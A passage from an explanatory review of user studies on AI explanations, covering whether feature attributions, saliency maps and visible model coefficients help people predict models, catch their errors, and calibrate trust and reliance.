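Participants still liked having explanations. On average across all the studies, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. When they learned how they had done on the task, their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5, between "fair" and "good." None reported doing better than they had expected.

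In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) included the comparison that HIVE lacked. They asked 320 non-experts to decide whether a network had labeled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence score. Some people also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the pixels that most support the label. Others also saw a map of the most prominent object, made by software that had no access to the network. A final group also saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

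The network had labeled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The rest had tiny alterations designed to make the network mislabel them. The table gives the average accuracy of people's decisions for ImageNet (1,000 classes of objects and animals) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds).

| Help beyond the confidence score | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
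| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. When the network labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, for example, photographs of real lorikeets showed that the bird's colors were wrong. A heatmap of the bird would look reasonable under either label. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, those shown similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time and those shown Grad-CAM 68.0%, though only five or six people saw each kind of explanation.

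On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate when they saw extremal perturbation heatmaps or similar photographs than when they saw only the confidence score. Grad-CAM also lowered accuracy, but not significantly. Much of the drop came from the altered photographs, where people who saw an explanation tended to agree with the network's wrong label. A heatmap might highlight a large part of the dog without showing which feature distinguished the breed, and the similar photographs often showed a breed that looked almost the same.

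The results also depend on how often the network is right. To estimate accuracy in normal use, Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and reweighted the others to match the original datasets, in which most labels are correct. People shown similar photographs then did best on dogs, with 82.9% accuracy. An explanation that encourages people to accept a label will look helpful when most labels are right and harmful when most are wrong, so if a study reports only one average, the result can depend on which images it used.

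Nguyen and colleagues say in their summary that attribution maps hurt performance on dogs compared with the network alone. On ordinary dog photographs, the network alone scored 81.1% when a program accepted every label above a fixed confidence level, and people shown attribution maps did worse. People shown only the confidence score also did worse than the network, so the maps cannot be the whole reason. Part of the reason is probably that most participants knew little about dog breeds.

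Heatmaps appeared to help on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The network alone scored 80.8%, people shown only its confidence score reached 84.8%, and people shown heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But a map of the most prominent object, which contained no information about the network, also helped, so some of the benefit may have come from directing people's attention to the object.

### Tasks in which attributions helped

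The best evidence that people can learn from attributions comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They asked crowd workers to predict a network's output, whether or not that output was correct. They recruited 1,150 workers and analyzed the answers of 723 who passed their checks. Each worker studied five photographs with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new ones, repeating this three times. Some workers saw attributions while they studied, but nobody saw them during the tests. The attributions therefore couldn't give away the test answers, and they helped only if people learned something from them that applied to new photographs.

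The researchers used three tasks. In the first, a network told wolves from huskies by the background, much like the snow detector Ribeiro and colleagues built. In the second, a network distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, a standard ImageNet network distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. In the two animal tasks, the researchers made sure the network misclassified half of the photographs, so people who just named the animal they saw would match the network only half the time.

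The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three tests. An asterisk marks methods that did significantly better than showing no map. The control map highlighted eye-catching parts of the photograph and did not depend on the network.

| Map shown while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
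| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted the wolf network's output 82.5% of the time, 21 percentage points more than people without a map. They must have set aside what they knew about wolves, because that knowledge would have misled them on half the photographs. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people only read their own expectations into attributions. The control map did not produce this improvement, so seeing a colorful picture was not enough to cause it.

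The choice of attribution method may partly explain the difference from the caption experiment. Kim and colleagues used integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, whose maps can look speckled. Grad-CAM's coarser maps make it easier to see whether the bright area covers the animal or the snow. The workers in the wolf experiment also had more chances to learn. They saw 15 examples and took three tests, while people in the caption experiment judged each combination of class and method from four photographs.

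No method helped people with the fox task. Colin and colleagues measured the maps to find out why. The fox maps were about as faithful as those in the other two tasks and no more complicated. The difference was that the highlighted parts of the two species looked very similar. A map can show that a network used the ears but not whether it relied on their shape, size or color. Location is enough when the evidence for the two classes is in different places, such as on an animal and in its background, but people have to guess when the classes differ in how the same body part looks.

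In this study, more faithful methods were not more useful to people and, if anything, were less useful. A developer who picks a method only by its faithfulness score could therefore choose one that people learn little from. The study covered only six methods and three tasks, though, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Fel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, concluded that attributions are sufficient to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Fel was also one of the two lead authors of the earlier study, so the thesis is not independent confirmation.

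### Testing expectations instead of looking for them

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, propose a way to keep people from reading their expectations into attributions. They imagine a clinician who uses AI to diagnose metabolic disorders and sees several heatmaps that highlight fat in the liver. Fatty liver is a known sign of such disorders, so the clinician may conclude that the network has learned to detect it. Under their proposal, the clinician would have to state this belief precisely and then test it on many images.

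The procedure starts with a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B." For a network that judges whether road scenes are dangerous, the hypothesis might be that if a picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, then the crossing receives at least 80% of the total attribution. Using outlines that people have drawn around the objects, a program finds all the pictures that contain both and computes the crossing's share of the attribution in each one.

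The program could simply count how often the share reaches 80%, but a picture with 79% would then count as the same kind of failure as one with 5%. Cinà and colleagues therefore add two measures. They choose one picture that fits the hypothesis as a reference and calculate how far every other attribution is from it. If $e_i$ is the attribution for picture $i$, $e_c$ is the reference and $d$ is the chosen distance, such as the difference between the two shares, the first measure is

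$$\text{MD} = \text{median}_i\; d(e_i, e_c)$$

A small median distance means the network's attributions are mostly alike and close to what the hypothesis describes. The second measure is the probability that a randomly chosen attribution fitting the hypothesis is closer to the reference than a randomly chosen one that does not fit. A value of 1 means distance separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does not separate them at all.

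In one test, a network classified a red shape as big or small compared with the other shapes in a picture, with 91.5% accuracy. The red shape received only a small part of the total SHAP attribution, although a user might assume from the accuracy that the network relied on it. Even together with the largest and smallest shapes, which determine the correct answer, it usually received less than half. Cinà and colleagues concluded that the network relied on spurious patterns. They may be right, but small random scores spread over a large background can also add up to more than half of the total, so the result might partly reflect noise in the SHAP values.

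Another test compared two language models with a known difference. One was trained on questions whose answers were always in the first sentence of a passage, and the other on questions whose answers could be anywhere in it. The first sentence consistently received a large share of the attribution in the first model, but its share varied much more in the second. The procedure could therefore distinguish the biased model from the unbiased one.

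This approach addresses misreading by having a program do the measuring. Users also have to say in advance what would count against their belief, which makes evidence harder to explain away. But they still choose which hypotheses to test, and someone who never thinks of checking the background will not find out that the network relies on it. Small choices can also change the result. In a test on artificial tabular data, the median distance fell from 0.20 to 0.09 when the researchers left an irrelevant feature out of the calculation. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure also assumes that the attributions are faithful to the model.

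The hypotheses in the image tests were only about location, so they had the same limitation as the fox maps. If 80% of the attribution falls on the liver, the clinician still does not know whether the network detects fat or something else there. Cinà and colleagues also tested the procedure on models, not people, so it is still unknown whether clinicians who use it would reach better conclusions than those who just look at the heatmaps.

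## The apartment-price experiments and what they show about trust

The claim that explanations do not raise trust in a model relies heavily on four experiments about apartment prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate what apartments had sold for, most of them with help from a model. Some could see the formula behind the model's predictions and others could not, but none saw a feature attribution. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, and published a revised version of the study in 2021.

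### The same predictions in four displays

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each one, including its bathrooms, square footage, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. The model was a linear formula, like the loan formula, and it came in two versions. The simpler version used only two of the facts:

predicted price = ($350,000 × bathrooms) + ($1,000 × square feet) − $260,000

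The other version kept these numbers and added coefficients for the remaining six facts. For each version, a random half of the participants saw the coefficients, and the other half saw a box labeled "model," with arrows showing which facts went into it. The resulting four groups differed in whether the coefficients were visible and whether the model used two or eight facts. A fifth group had no model.

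The two versions were about equally accurate. The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose apartments for which the rounded predictions matched, with one exception. Because the model gave all four groups the same advice, any difference in their behavior had to come from how the model looked.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk. Those given a model first practiced on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the price and then learned the actual price. They then moved on to 12 new apartments and were not told the actual prices. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the selling price themselves.

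The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice when the formula was badly wrong. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula put it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented Apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. That price includes $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which few buyers would pay in such a small apartment.

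### Better understanding without closer following

The visible two-feature group guessed the model's predictions best (p < 0.001). On average, its guesses were up to $129,000 closer to them than those of the other groups. Seeing coefficients helped only when there were two, and people who saw all eight guessed worse than people who saw none.

This result does not fit the claim by Ghorbani and colleagues, who cited the study partly as evidence that explanations do not increase understanding. Predicting a model's output is a reasonable test of understanding, and participants did it much better when they could see a simple formula.

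To measure how closely people followed the model, the researchers calculated the gap between its prediction $m$ and the participant's own estimate $u_a$:

$$\text{deviation} = |m - u_a|$$

The researchers expected the visible two-feature group to deviate less than the hidden eight-feature group on the ten ordinary apartments, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.5). They had chosen a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller one.

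People would have made smaller errors on those ten apartments if they had followed the model more closely. People with a model made smaller errors than people without one, but larger errors than the model itself. Average error differed by at most $16,000 among the four groups, on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

On apartment 12, where the model's prediction was bad, people who could see its coefficients stayed closer to that prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003). The group that saw the coefficients of the two-feature model put the price at $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's prediction. On apartment 11, people with no model were the most accurate, and people with visible coefficients were less accurate than people with hidden ones. The researchers had expected visible coefficients to help, because anyone who can see that the model adds a flat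 $350,000 per bathroom could spot the mistake.

Unfamiliar prices could have caused some of these results, because $1.5 million for a one-bedroom apartment may not look strange to someone who has never shopped for a home in Manhattan. The second experiment therefore divided the prices by ten and repeated the procedure with 750 new participants. The visible two-feature group again guessed the model's predictions best but did not follow them significantly more closely than the hidden eight-feature group (p = 0.63). People who saw coefficients again made worse estimates for apartment 12 than people who did not.

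### What people said about the model

Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that each prediction was right. These ratings are the study's closest measure of stated trust, although they concern single predictions and not the model as a whole.

In the first experiment, the visible two-feature group gave ratings averaging 0.25 points higher than the hidden eight-feature group's (p < 0.001). Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the ratings, was 0.23; researchers usually call 0.2 small. In the second experiment, d was 0.07 and the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). The researchers had not preregistered either comparison.

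Together, the two experiments are better evidence for a very slight increase in stated trust than for no increase, because both differences were in the same direction and the second experiment was smaller. The extra confidence in the first experiment did not lead people to follow the visible model more closely.

### Weight of advice

Deviation is an imperfect measure of reliance. Suppose the model predicts $1.7 million for an apartment. One person first estimates $1.2 million, sees the prediction and moves to $1.5 million. Another estimates $1.5 million from the start and ignores the model. Both end up $200,000 from the prediction, although only the first person relied on it.

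The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, used a measure that separates the two cases. Weight of advice compares how far a person moved with how far they could have moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction $m$, and $u_2$ is their estimate afterward. The person who moved from $1.2 million to $1.5 million scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, the person who ignored the model scores 0, and someone who adopts the prediction scores 1. The measure is undefined when a person's first estimate equals the prediction, so the researchers left those cases out. Someone who moved from $1.2 million down to $0.9 million, away from the prediction, would also score 0.6, because the measure ignores direction.

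Participants estimated all 12 prices before they saw any model. The researchers chose this order because of an earlier trial in which people estimated one apartment's price, saw the model's prediction and revised their estimate before moving to the next. In that trial, the initial estimates of the group shown the visible two-feature model drifted toward the model's predictions before participants had seen them. Participants had probably learned the price the model gave a bathroom from earlier apartments and started using it themselves. The model influenced people beyond the predictions they had seen, much as LIME scores had a lasting effect on the investors in the experiment by Bauer and colleagues. Neither deviation nor weight of advice would properly detect this kind of influence.

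The visible two-feature group's average weight of advice was 0.64, again not significantly different from the hidden eight-feature group's (p = 0.21). A fifth group saw the hidden eight-feature display labeled "Human Expert" instead of "Model." Its average was 0.61, and the label made no significant difference either.

### A comparison that changes two things

All of these null results about reliance come from comparing the visible two-feature group with the hidden eight-feature group. These groups saw the displays that seemed most and least interpretable, but the displays differed in both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients, so the two effects can mask each other. Comparing everyone who saw coefficients with everyone who did not is a more useful way to test whether explanations affect reliance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report the statistics for this comparison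 in an appendix.

| Experiment and measure | Visible two-feature against hidden eight-feature | All visible against all hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1, deviation | No significant difference (p = 0.50) | Visible groups followed less closely (p = 0.016) |
| 2, deviation | No significant difference (p = 0.63) | Visible groups followed slightly less closely, not significant (p = 0.069) |
| 3, deviation | No significant difference (p = 0.38) | Visible groups followed more closely (p = 0.041) |
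| 3, weight of advice | No significant difference (p = 0.21) | Visible groups gave the model more weight (p = 0.001) |

Seeing the coefficients led people to follow the model more in some cases and less in others. In the third experiment, both groups that saw the coefficients had an average weight of advice of 0.64. The group given the two-feature model with its coefficients hidden had the lowest average, 0.55, but it is not part of the main comparison.

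The reversal may be due to what people knew about the model's record. In the first two experiments, they had watched it predict ten prices and seen how close it came. In the third, they practiced on three apartments without the model, so they had no record to judge it by. A visible formula may reassure people who haven't seen the model's results, but matter less to people who have, or even put them off. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed in other ways too and these comparisons were not the preregistered tests. Still, in the strongest of the four results (p = 0.001), transparency increased reliance, while people usually cite the study for the opposite effect.

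### Why visible coefficients hid a bad prediction

In the third experiment, people who saw coefficients were no worse than the others at correcting the model on apartments 11 and 12. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for the change. The first is information overload. A screen full of numbers may distract people from the apartment itself, so they don't notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. People in the third experiment had already priced each apartment without seeing the model, so they had a better chance to notice.

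The other is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen or stated. In the first two experiments, people gave their estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Someone who knew the formula guessed a high price for apartment 12 and may have stuck near it, while someone who did not know the formula assumed that the model would take the odd layout into account and started from a lower guess.

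The fourth experiment tried to separate these explanations. All 800 participants saw the two-feature model, and half also saw its coefficients. The researchers removed that anchor by no longer asking participants to guess the model's prediction. They used the three-bathroom apartment again and added one with the same rooms in only 350 square feet, for which the formula gives $1.14 million. In a red message above these apartments, they warned half the participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take it into account.

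Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated predictions for both apartments than those who did not (p < 0.001). With the message, both groups departed further from the model, and the difference between them was no longer significant for either apartment (p = 0.996 and p = 0.10). Anchoring on one's own guess therefore cannot fully explain these results.

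These results fit information overload but do not prove it. The researchers did not record where people looked or what they were thinking, a gap they acknowledge. Also, if overload were the cause, eight coefficients should distract people more than two. That held for ordinary apartments, where the visible eight-feature group was the worst at guessing the model's predictions and the least accurate. On apartment 12, however, the visible two-feature group had the average closest to the model's mistaken prediction, even though it had only two coefficients and a constant to read.

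Another possibility is that the coefficients persuaded people. "$350,000 per bathroom" gives a reason to believe that a third bathroom makes an apartment expensive, and someone who noticed the odd layout might accept the high price because the formula accounts for it. The red message would counter this too, because it both pointed out the layout and told people to adjust for it. A tidier display could help if people overlook the layout, but could make things worse if the formula persuades them.

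Either way, the researchers sensibly suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hiding its internals until someone asks to see them. They present these as ideas to test, although the fourth experiment already supports the warning.

### Trust in 2018 and deviation in 2021

The study is known as evidence about trust partly because of its wording. In an earlier version, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the hypothesis about following the model under the heading "Trust." They wrote that "small deviations from the model's predictions indicate high trust in the model," and their abstract reported no significant difference in "multiple measures of trust." In the 2021 version, they report the same experiments but call the measure "deviation" and write about how closely people follow the model.

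Ghorbani and colleagues wrote before that revision, so their criticism matched the terms the paper used at the time. The experiments, though, mainly measured reliance.

Researchers commonly confused trust with reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out that they had also used weight of advice as an objective measure of trust, although it measures reliance. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers measure trust, found several studies in which questionnaires and behavioral measures produced different results.

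In the apartment task, people could deviate from the model's prediction without distrusting the model. Those with the two-feature model could see six facts that it ignored, so someone might think highly of the model and still subtract something from its prediction because of a steep maintenance fee.

### The case for applying the results to attributions

As with the loan formula, anyone who can see the coefficients can work out the attribution. The table shows the attribution for apartment 12. The last column uses the average of the ten ordinary test apartments (1.3 bathrooms and 1,002 square feet) as its baseline. SHAP would treat the formula the same way if those ten apartments were its reference data.

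| Part of the formula | Coefficient on the screen | Contribution, baseline of zeros | Contribution, average apartment as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms | $350,000 each | +$1,050,000 | +$595,000 |
| 726 square feet | $1,000 each | +$726,000 | −$276,000 |
| Fixed adjustment | −$260,000 | −$260,000 | None |
| Total | | $1,516,000 | $319,000 above the average prediction |

Participants who could see the model's coefficients had a perfectly faithful explanation that stayed the same for every apartment. Attributions for a deep network are seldom as faithful or as stable. If the complete explanation did not help people catch the model's mistakes, a partial and possibly unstable one seems unlikely to. LIME's attributions most closely resemble what these participants saw, because they are themselves the coefficients of a small linear model.

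Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also argue that participants in the hidden groups should behave like people using any opaque model, because these participants had no reason to think that the model they used was a simple formula rather than, say, a neural network.

### The case against

That argument justifies treating the hidden groups as stand-ins for users of a black-box model, but it doesn't show that the visible groups resemble users of SHAP. Even the hidden display was partly transparent, because its arrows showed which facts the model used. Someone who gets a prediction from a deep network usually has no such list, so an attribution would add more than the coefficients did here.

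An attribution also presents the information differently. The coefficient for bathrooms looked the same for every apartment, so it did not mark apartment 12 as odd. A SHAP chart would have shown a bar of +$595,000 for bathrooms, far longer than the bars for ordinary one-bathroom apartments. The long bar might have alerted people to the problem, as the red message did, or given them a more vivid reason to accept the price. The apartment experiments cannot show which would have happened, because the coefficients appeared in only one format.

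The participants and setting also limit the results. The participants were laypeople who received a flat payment of between $1.00 and $2.50, so a careless estimate did not reduce their pay. A mortgage lender who works with valuations every day might have recognized the bathroom coefficient as absurd. But many people who see attributions are also laypeople, and the stakes were low in every group, so low stakes alone cannot explain why visible coefficients made error correction worse.

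The results apply most directly to charts of LIME or SHAP scores for a model with a few familiar inputs. In that setting, they give good reason to doubt that showing people how a model works will help them notice when it is wrong. They don't support the claim that attributions leave trust unchanged, because stated confidence rose slightly in one experiment and weight of advice rose in another.

The connection is much weaker for saliency maps. A heatmap has no coefficients, so people can't use it to calculate what the network will predict for the next photograph. Predicting the model's output was the only thing the visible formula clearly helped people do. A heatmap also has few numbers that could overload people, though it can still persuade them. Testing whether attributions change trust requires experiments that show people attributions, such as *Challenging common interpretability assumptions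 in feature attribution explanations* (2020), which used a placebo explanation as a control, and *CX-ToM* (2021), which compared saliency maps with no explanation.

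## Controlled experiments that show people attributions and measure trust

Researchers can test whether attributions change trust by showing two groups the same predictions and giving attributions to only one group. Since 2023, several teams have run roughly this kind of experiment with members of the public, mostly using SHAP. Stated trust did not change in one experiment and rose in another. In a third, it was lower among people who understood the model better.

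### Subleases, houses and loans

*Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) reports an experiment with 380 people from Mechanical Turk, who imagined subleasing six apartments. For each apartment, they named a price, saw an AI's recommendation and then settled on a final price. One group of 130 saw only the recommendation. Another 143 also saw a text explanation of which features had mattered, a simple form of feature attribution. The other 107 saw a counterfactual explanation, which adds how the apartment would have to differ for the AI to recommend another price.

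Software simulated the AI's advice by randomly moving each participant's first price estimate up or down by 10% to 20%. This kept the advice at a similar distance from everyone's estimate, but it meant that no price was correct. The researchers could therefore measure stated trust (with a 12-item questionnaire) and reliance (with weight of advice), but not calibrated trust.

| Measure | No explanation | Feature importance | Counterfactual |
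|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.01 | 4.95 | 5.10 |
| Weight of advice to raise the price | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Weight of advice to lower the price | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Stated trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.46), and neither did weight of advice over all six apartments. In a follow-up analysis of advice to lower the price, people with counterfactuals gave the advice more weight than people with no explanation (p = 0.02), but feature importance made no significant difference (p = 0.27). The counterfactual result is weak evidence because it is one of six such comparisons.

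Overall, people followed advice to lower a price more than advice to raise it. The researchers suggest that participants worried about asking too much and finding no tenant. But that worry should also have affected the group without explanations, which gave both kinds of advice the same weight.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) used a real model, a random forest that predicted house prices from ten features. The data was artificial but modeled on the Dutch housing market. They randomly assigned 236 people to see no explanation, SHAP scores, or one of two kinds of counterfactual. One kind gives a single value for each feature. For example, the AI would predict €50,000 less if the living area were 90 square meters. The other kind gives a range, such as 85 to 95 square meters.

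Participants estimated the prices of 20 houses while seeing the AI's prediction and the explanation. For another 20, they guessed both the price and the AI's prediction before seeing either. They learned the true price after each of these 40 houses. For the last 30 houses, they chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. Röber and colleagues call this choice "demonstrated trust," but it measures reliance.

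People who had seen SHAP scores did not choose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations, and their own estimates for the first 20 houses were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.163). Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often (p < 0.01) and made smaller errors (p < 0.05). Choosing the AI was generally sensible, because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But when the researchers hid three of the ten features, people in every group chose the AI most of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference.

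Röber and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the types of explanation. Compared with no explanation, ranges reduced errors by 0.16 standard deviations and SHAP reduced them by 0.10. The accuracy data therefore does not support the researchers' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. One of the six groups had no AI. Another saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. The remaining four saw all of this plus one kind of explanation: SHAP scores, similar applications, an if-then rule or counterfactuals. Participants practiced on eight applications with feedback, then decided on eight more without feedback and earned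 a small bonus for each correct decision. Cau and Spano chose the second eight so that the model was wrong about three of them, to see whether people would follow its wrong predictions.

The odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times as high with SHAP as with no AI (p = 0.035). Cau and Spano report no improvement because they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 to account for testing several hypotheses. The comparison also could not isolate the effect of SHAP, since the people who saw SHAP scores also saw the model's prediction. When Cau and Spano compared the groups directly, they found no significant differences in accuracy.

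The model's confidence had a much clearer effect, with high confidence more than tripling the odds that people agreed with the prediction. But confidence was a bad guide to accuracy in this test, as the model was right about two of its four high-confidence predictions and three of its four low-confidence ones.

In a companion analysis, Cau and Spano split participants into two halves by their need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The halves did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how hard they found the task (p = 0.47), although Cau and Spano had expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to benefit more from the explanations. Ten of the participants who saw SHAP scores said they needed to know why each attribute had the weight it did.

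### Trust and overreliance in a car-price task

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), argue that an explanation can help people spot an AI's mistakes and also make them more likely to accept those mistakes. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Of the 200, 102 saw SHAP scores with the AI's answers and 98 saw no explanation. The AI was a random forest with a test accuracy of 98%, but the researchers tampered with its inputs until it was right about only half the cars. Participants never learned how well they or the AI had done.

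The researchers counted how often participants changed a wrong answer to the AI's correct one (a good switch) or a correct answer to the AI's wrong one (a bad switch). The average participant made 0.6 good switches and 1.0 bad ones, so the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good.

Matschak and colleagues report in their summary that the transparency created by explanations increased trust in the AI's competence and led to more bad switches. The simple comparison between people who saw SHAP scores and people who did not provides weaker evidence.

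| Measure | Correlation with seeing SHAP scores |
|---|---|
| How transparent the AI seemed | 0.230 |
| How responsible the AI seemed for the outcome | 0.100 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 0.097 |
| Good switches | 0.039 |
| Bad switches | 0.105 |

In a sample of 200, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for transparency does. The correlations for trust and bad switches are equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.2, a small effect that an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect.

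The stronger claims come from a path model, which estimates how several measures are linked in a chain. SHAP scores made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who gave those ratings made more bad switches. But if two people gave the same ratings for competence and responsibility, the one who found the AI more transparent tended to make fewer bad switches. Matschak and colleagues interpret this last link as the direct benefit of transparency. On a standardized scale, the three links from transparency to bad switches add up as follows:

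$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.211}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{0.217}_{\text{through responsibility}} = 0.173$$

On balance, people who found the AI more transparent made more bad switches. But SHAP scores raised perceived transparency by only 0.192 on the same scale, so the model implies that the scores themselves had a very small effect on bad switches, an increase of about 0.03 (0.192 × 0.173).

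The direction of the links is also uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned the SHAP scores but not participants' opinions of the AI. Participants rated its transparency, competence and responsibility after the last car, so someone who had followed it throughout may have rated it highly to justify doing so. If the links are causal, they suggest that transparency makes people more willing to follow an AI without helping them decide when to follow it, since its total effect on good switches (0.174) was almost the same as its effect on bad ones.

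### More detail about a discriminatory model

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that nobody should trust. It predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

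The 83 participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass. A basic group of 28 saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the university the model came from. Another 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The last 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the exam results of similar candidates. The extra information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

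| Measure | Basic information | With accuracy statistics | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Perceived fairness on race, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The group with the most information trusted the model significantly more than the basic group. They also agreed with its predictions 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and followed its wrong predictions 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the basic group mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

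Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature-importance scores because faithful scores would have shown that the model relied entirely on race and gender and ignored grades. The experiment is evidence that people can trust a model more because the screen around its prediction looks thorough. It is not evidence against feature attributions, since participants never saw any. A bank could get the same effect by surrounding a SHAP chart with unnecessary statistics.

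Other experimenters have raised people's trust in models by showing them misleading explanations. People can also be misled when nobody intends it. The graduate students who rated the steadier saliency maps trusted less accurate networks more.

### When lower trust is the right result

An attribution can be useful by lowering trust, as when LIME led students to distrust the snow detector. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied this with 818 people and a model that recommended whether to approve loans. The model used five facts about each applicant, including sex, and in a test set it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw explanations of seven decisions and answered questions about what the model had done, whether it was biased and how much they trusted it.

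The researchers first divided 438 of these people among six existing displays. LIME, ELI5 and two SHAP charts show feature attributions. The SHAP waterfall chart gives each attribution score its own bar, and the SHAP force chart combines them all into one bar. The other two displays are ceteris-paribus plots, which show how the prediction would change if one feature changed, and Anchors, which gives if-then rules. The table shows average scores for understanding, perceived bias and trust, with higher numbers meaning more of each.

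| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force chart | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus plots | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the model much better with the four attribution displays but trusted it less. Among individuals, the correlation between understanding and trust was −0.28, and perceived bias accounted for nearly all of it. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Through perceived bias, then, each extra point of understanding went with 0.63 fewer points of trust. When the researchers controlled for perceived bias, understanding had no significant link with trust (p = 0.49).

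Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments to test cause and effect, each comparing two versions of a display or model:

- Adding exact numbers to the ceteris-paribus plots improved understanding (d = 0.68), raised perceived bias (d = 0.22) and lowered trust (d = −0.26).
- Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one, explained in the same way, lowered perceived bias (d = −0.33) and raised trust (d = 0.44).
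- Making the display more complicated while keeping the unfair model lowered perceived bias (d = −0.27) and raised trust (d = 0.20).

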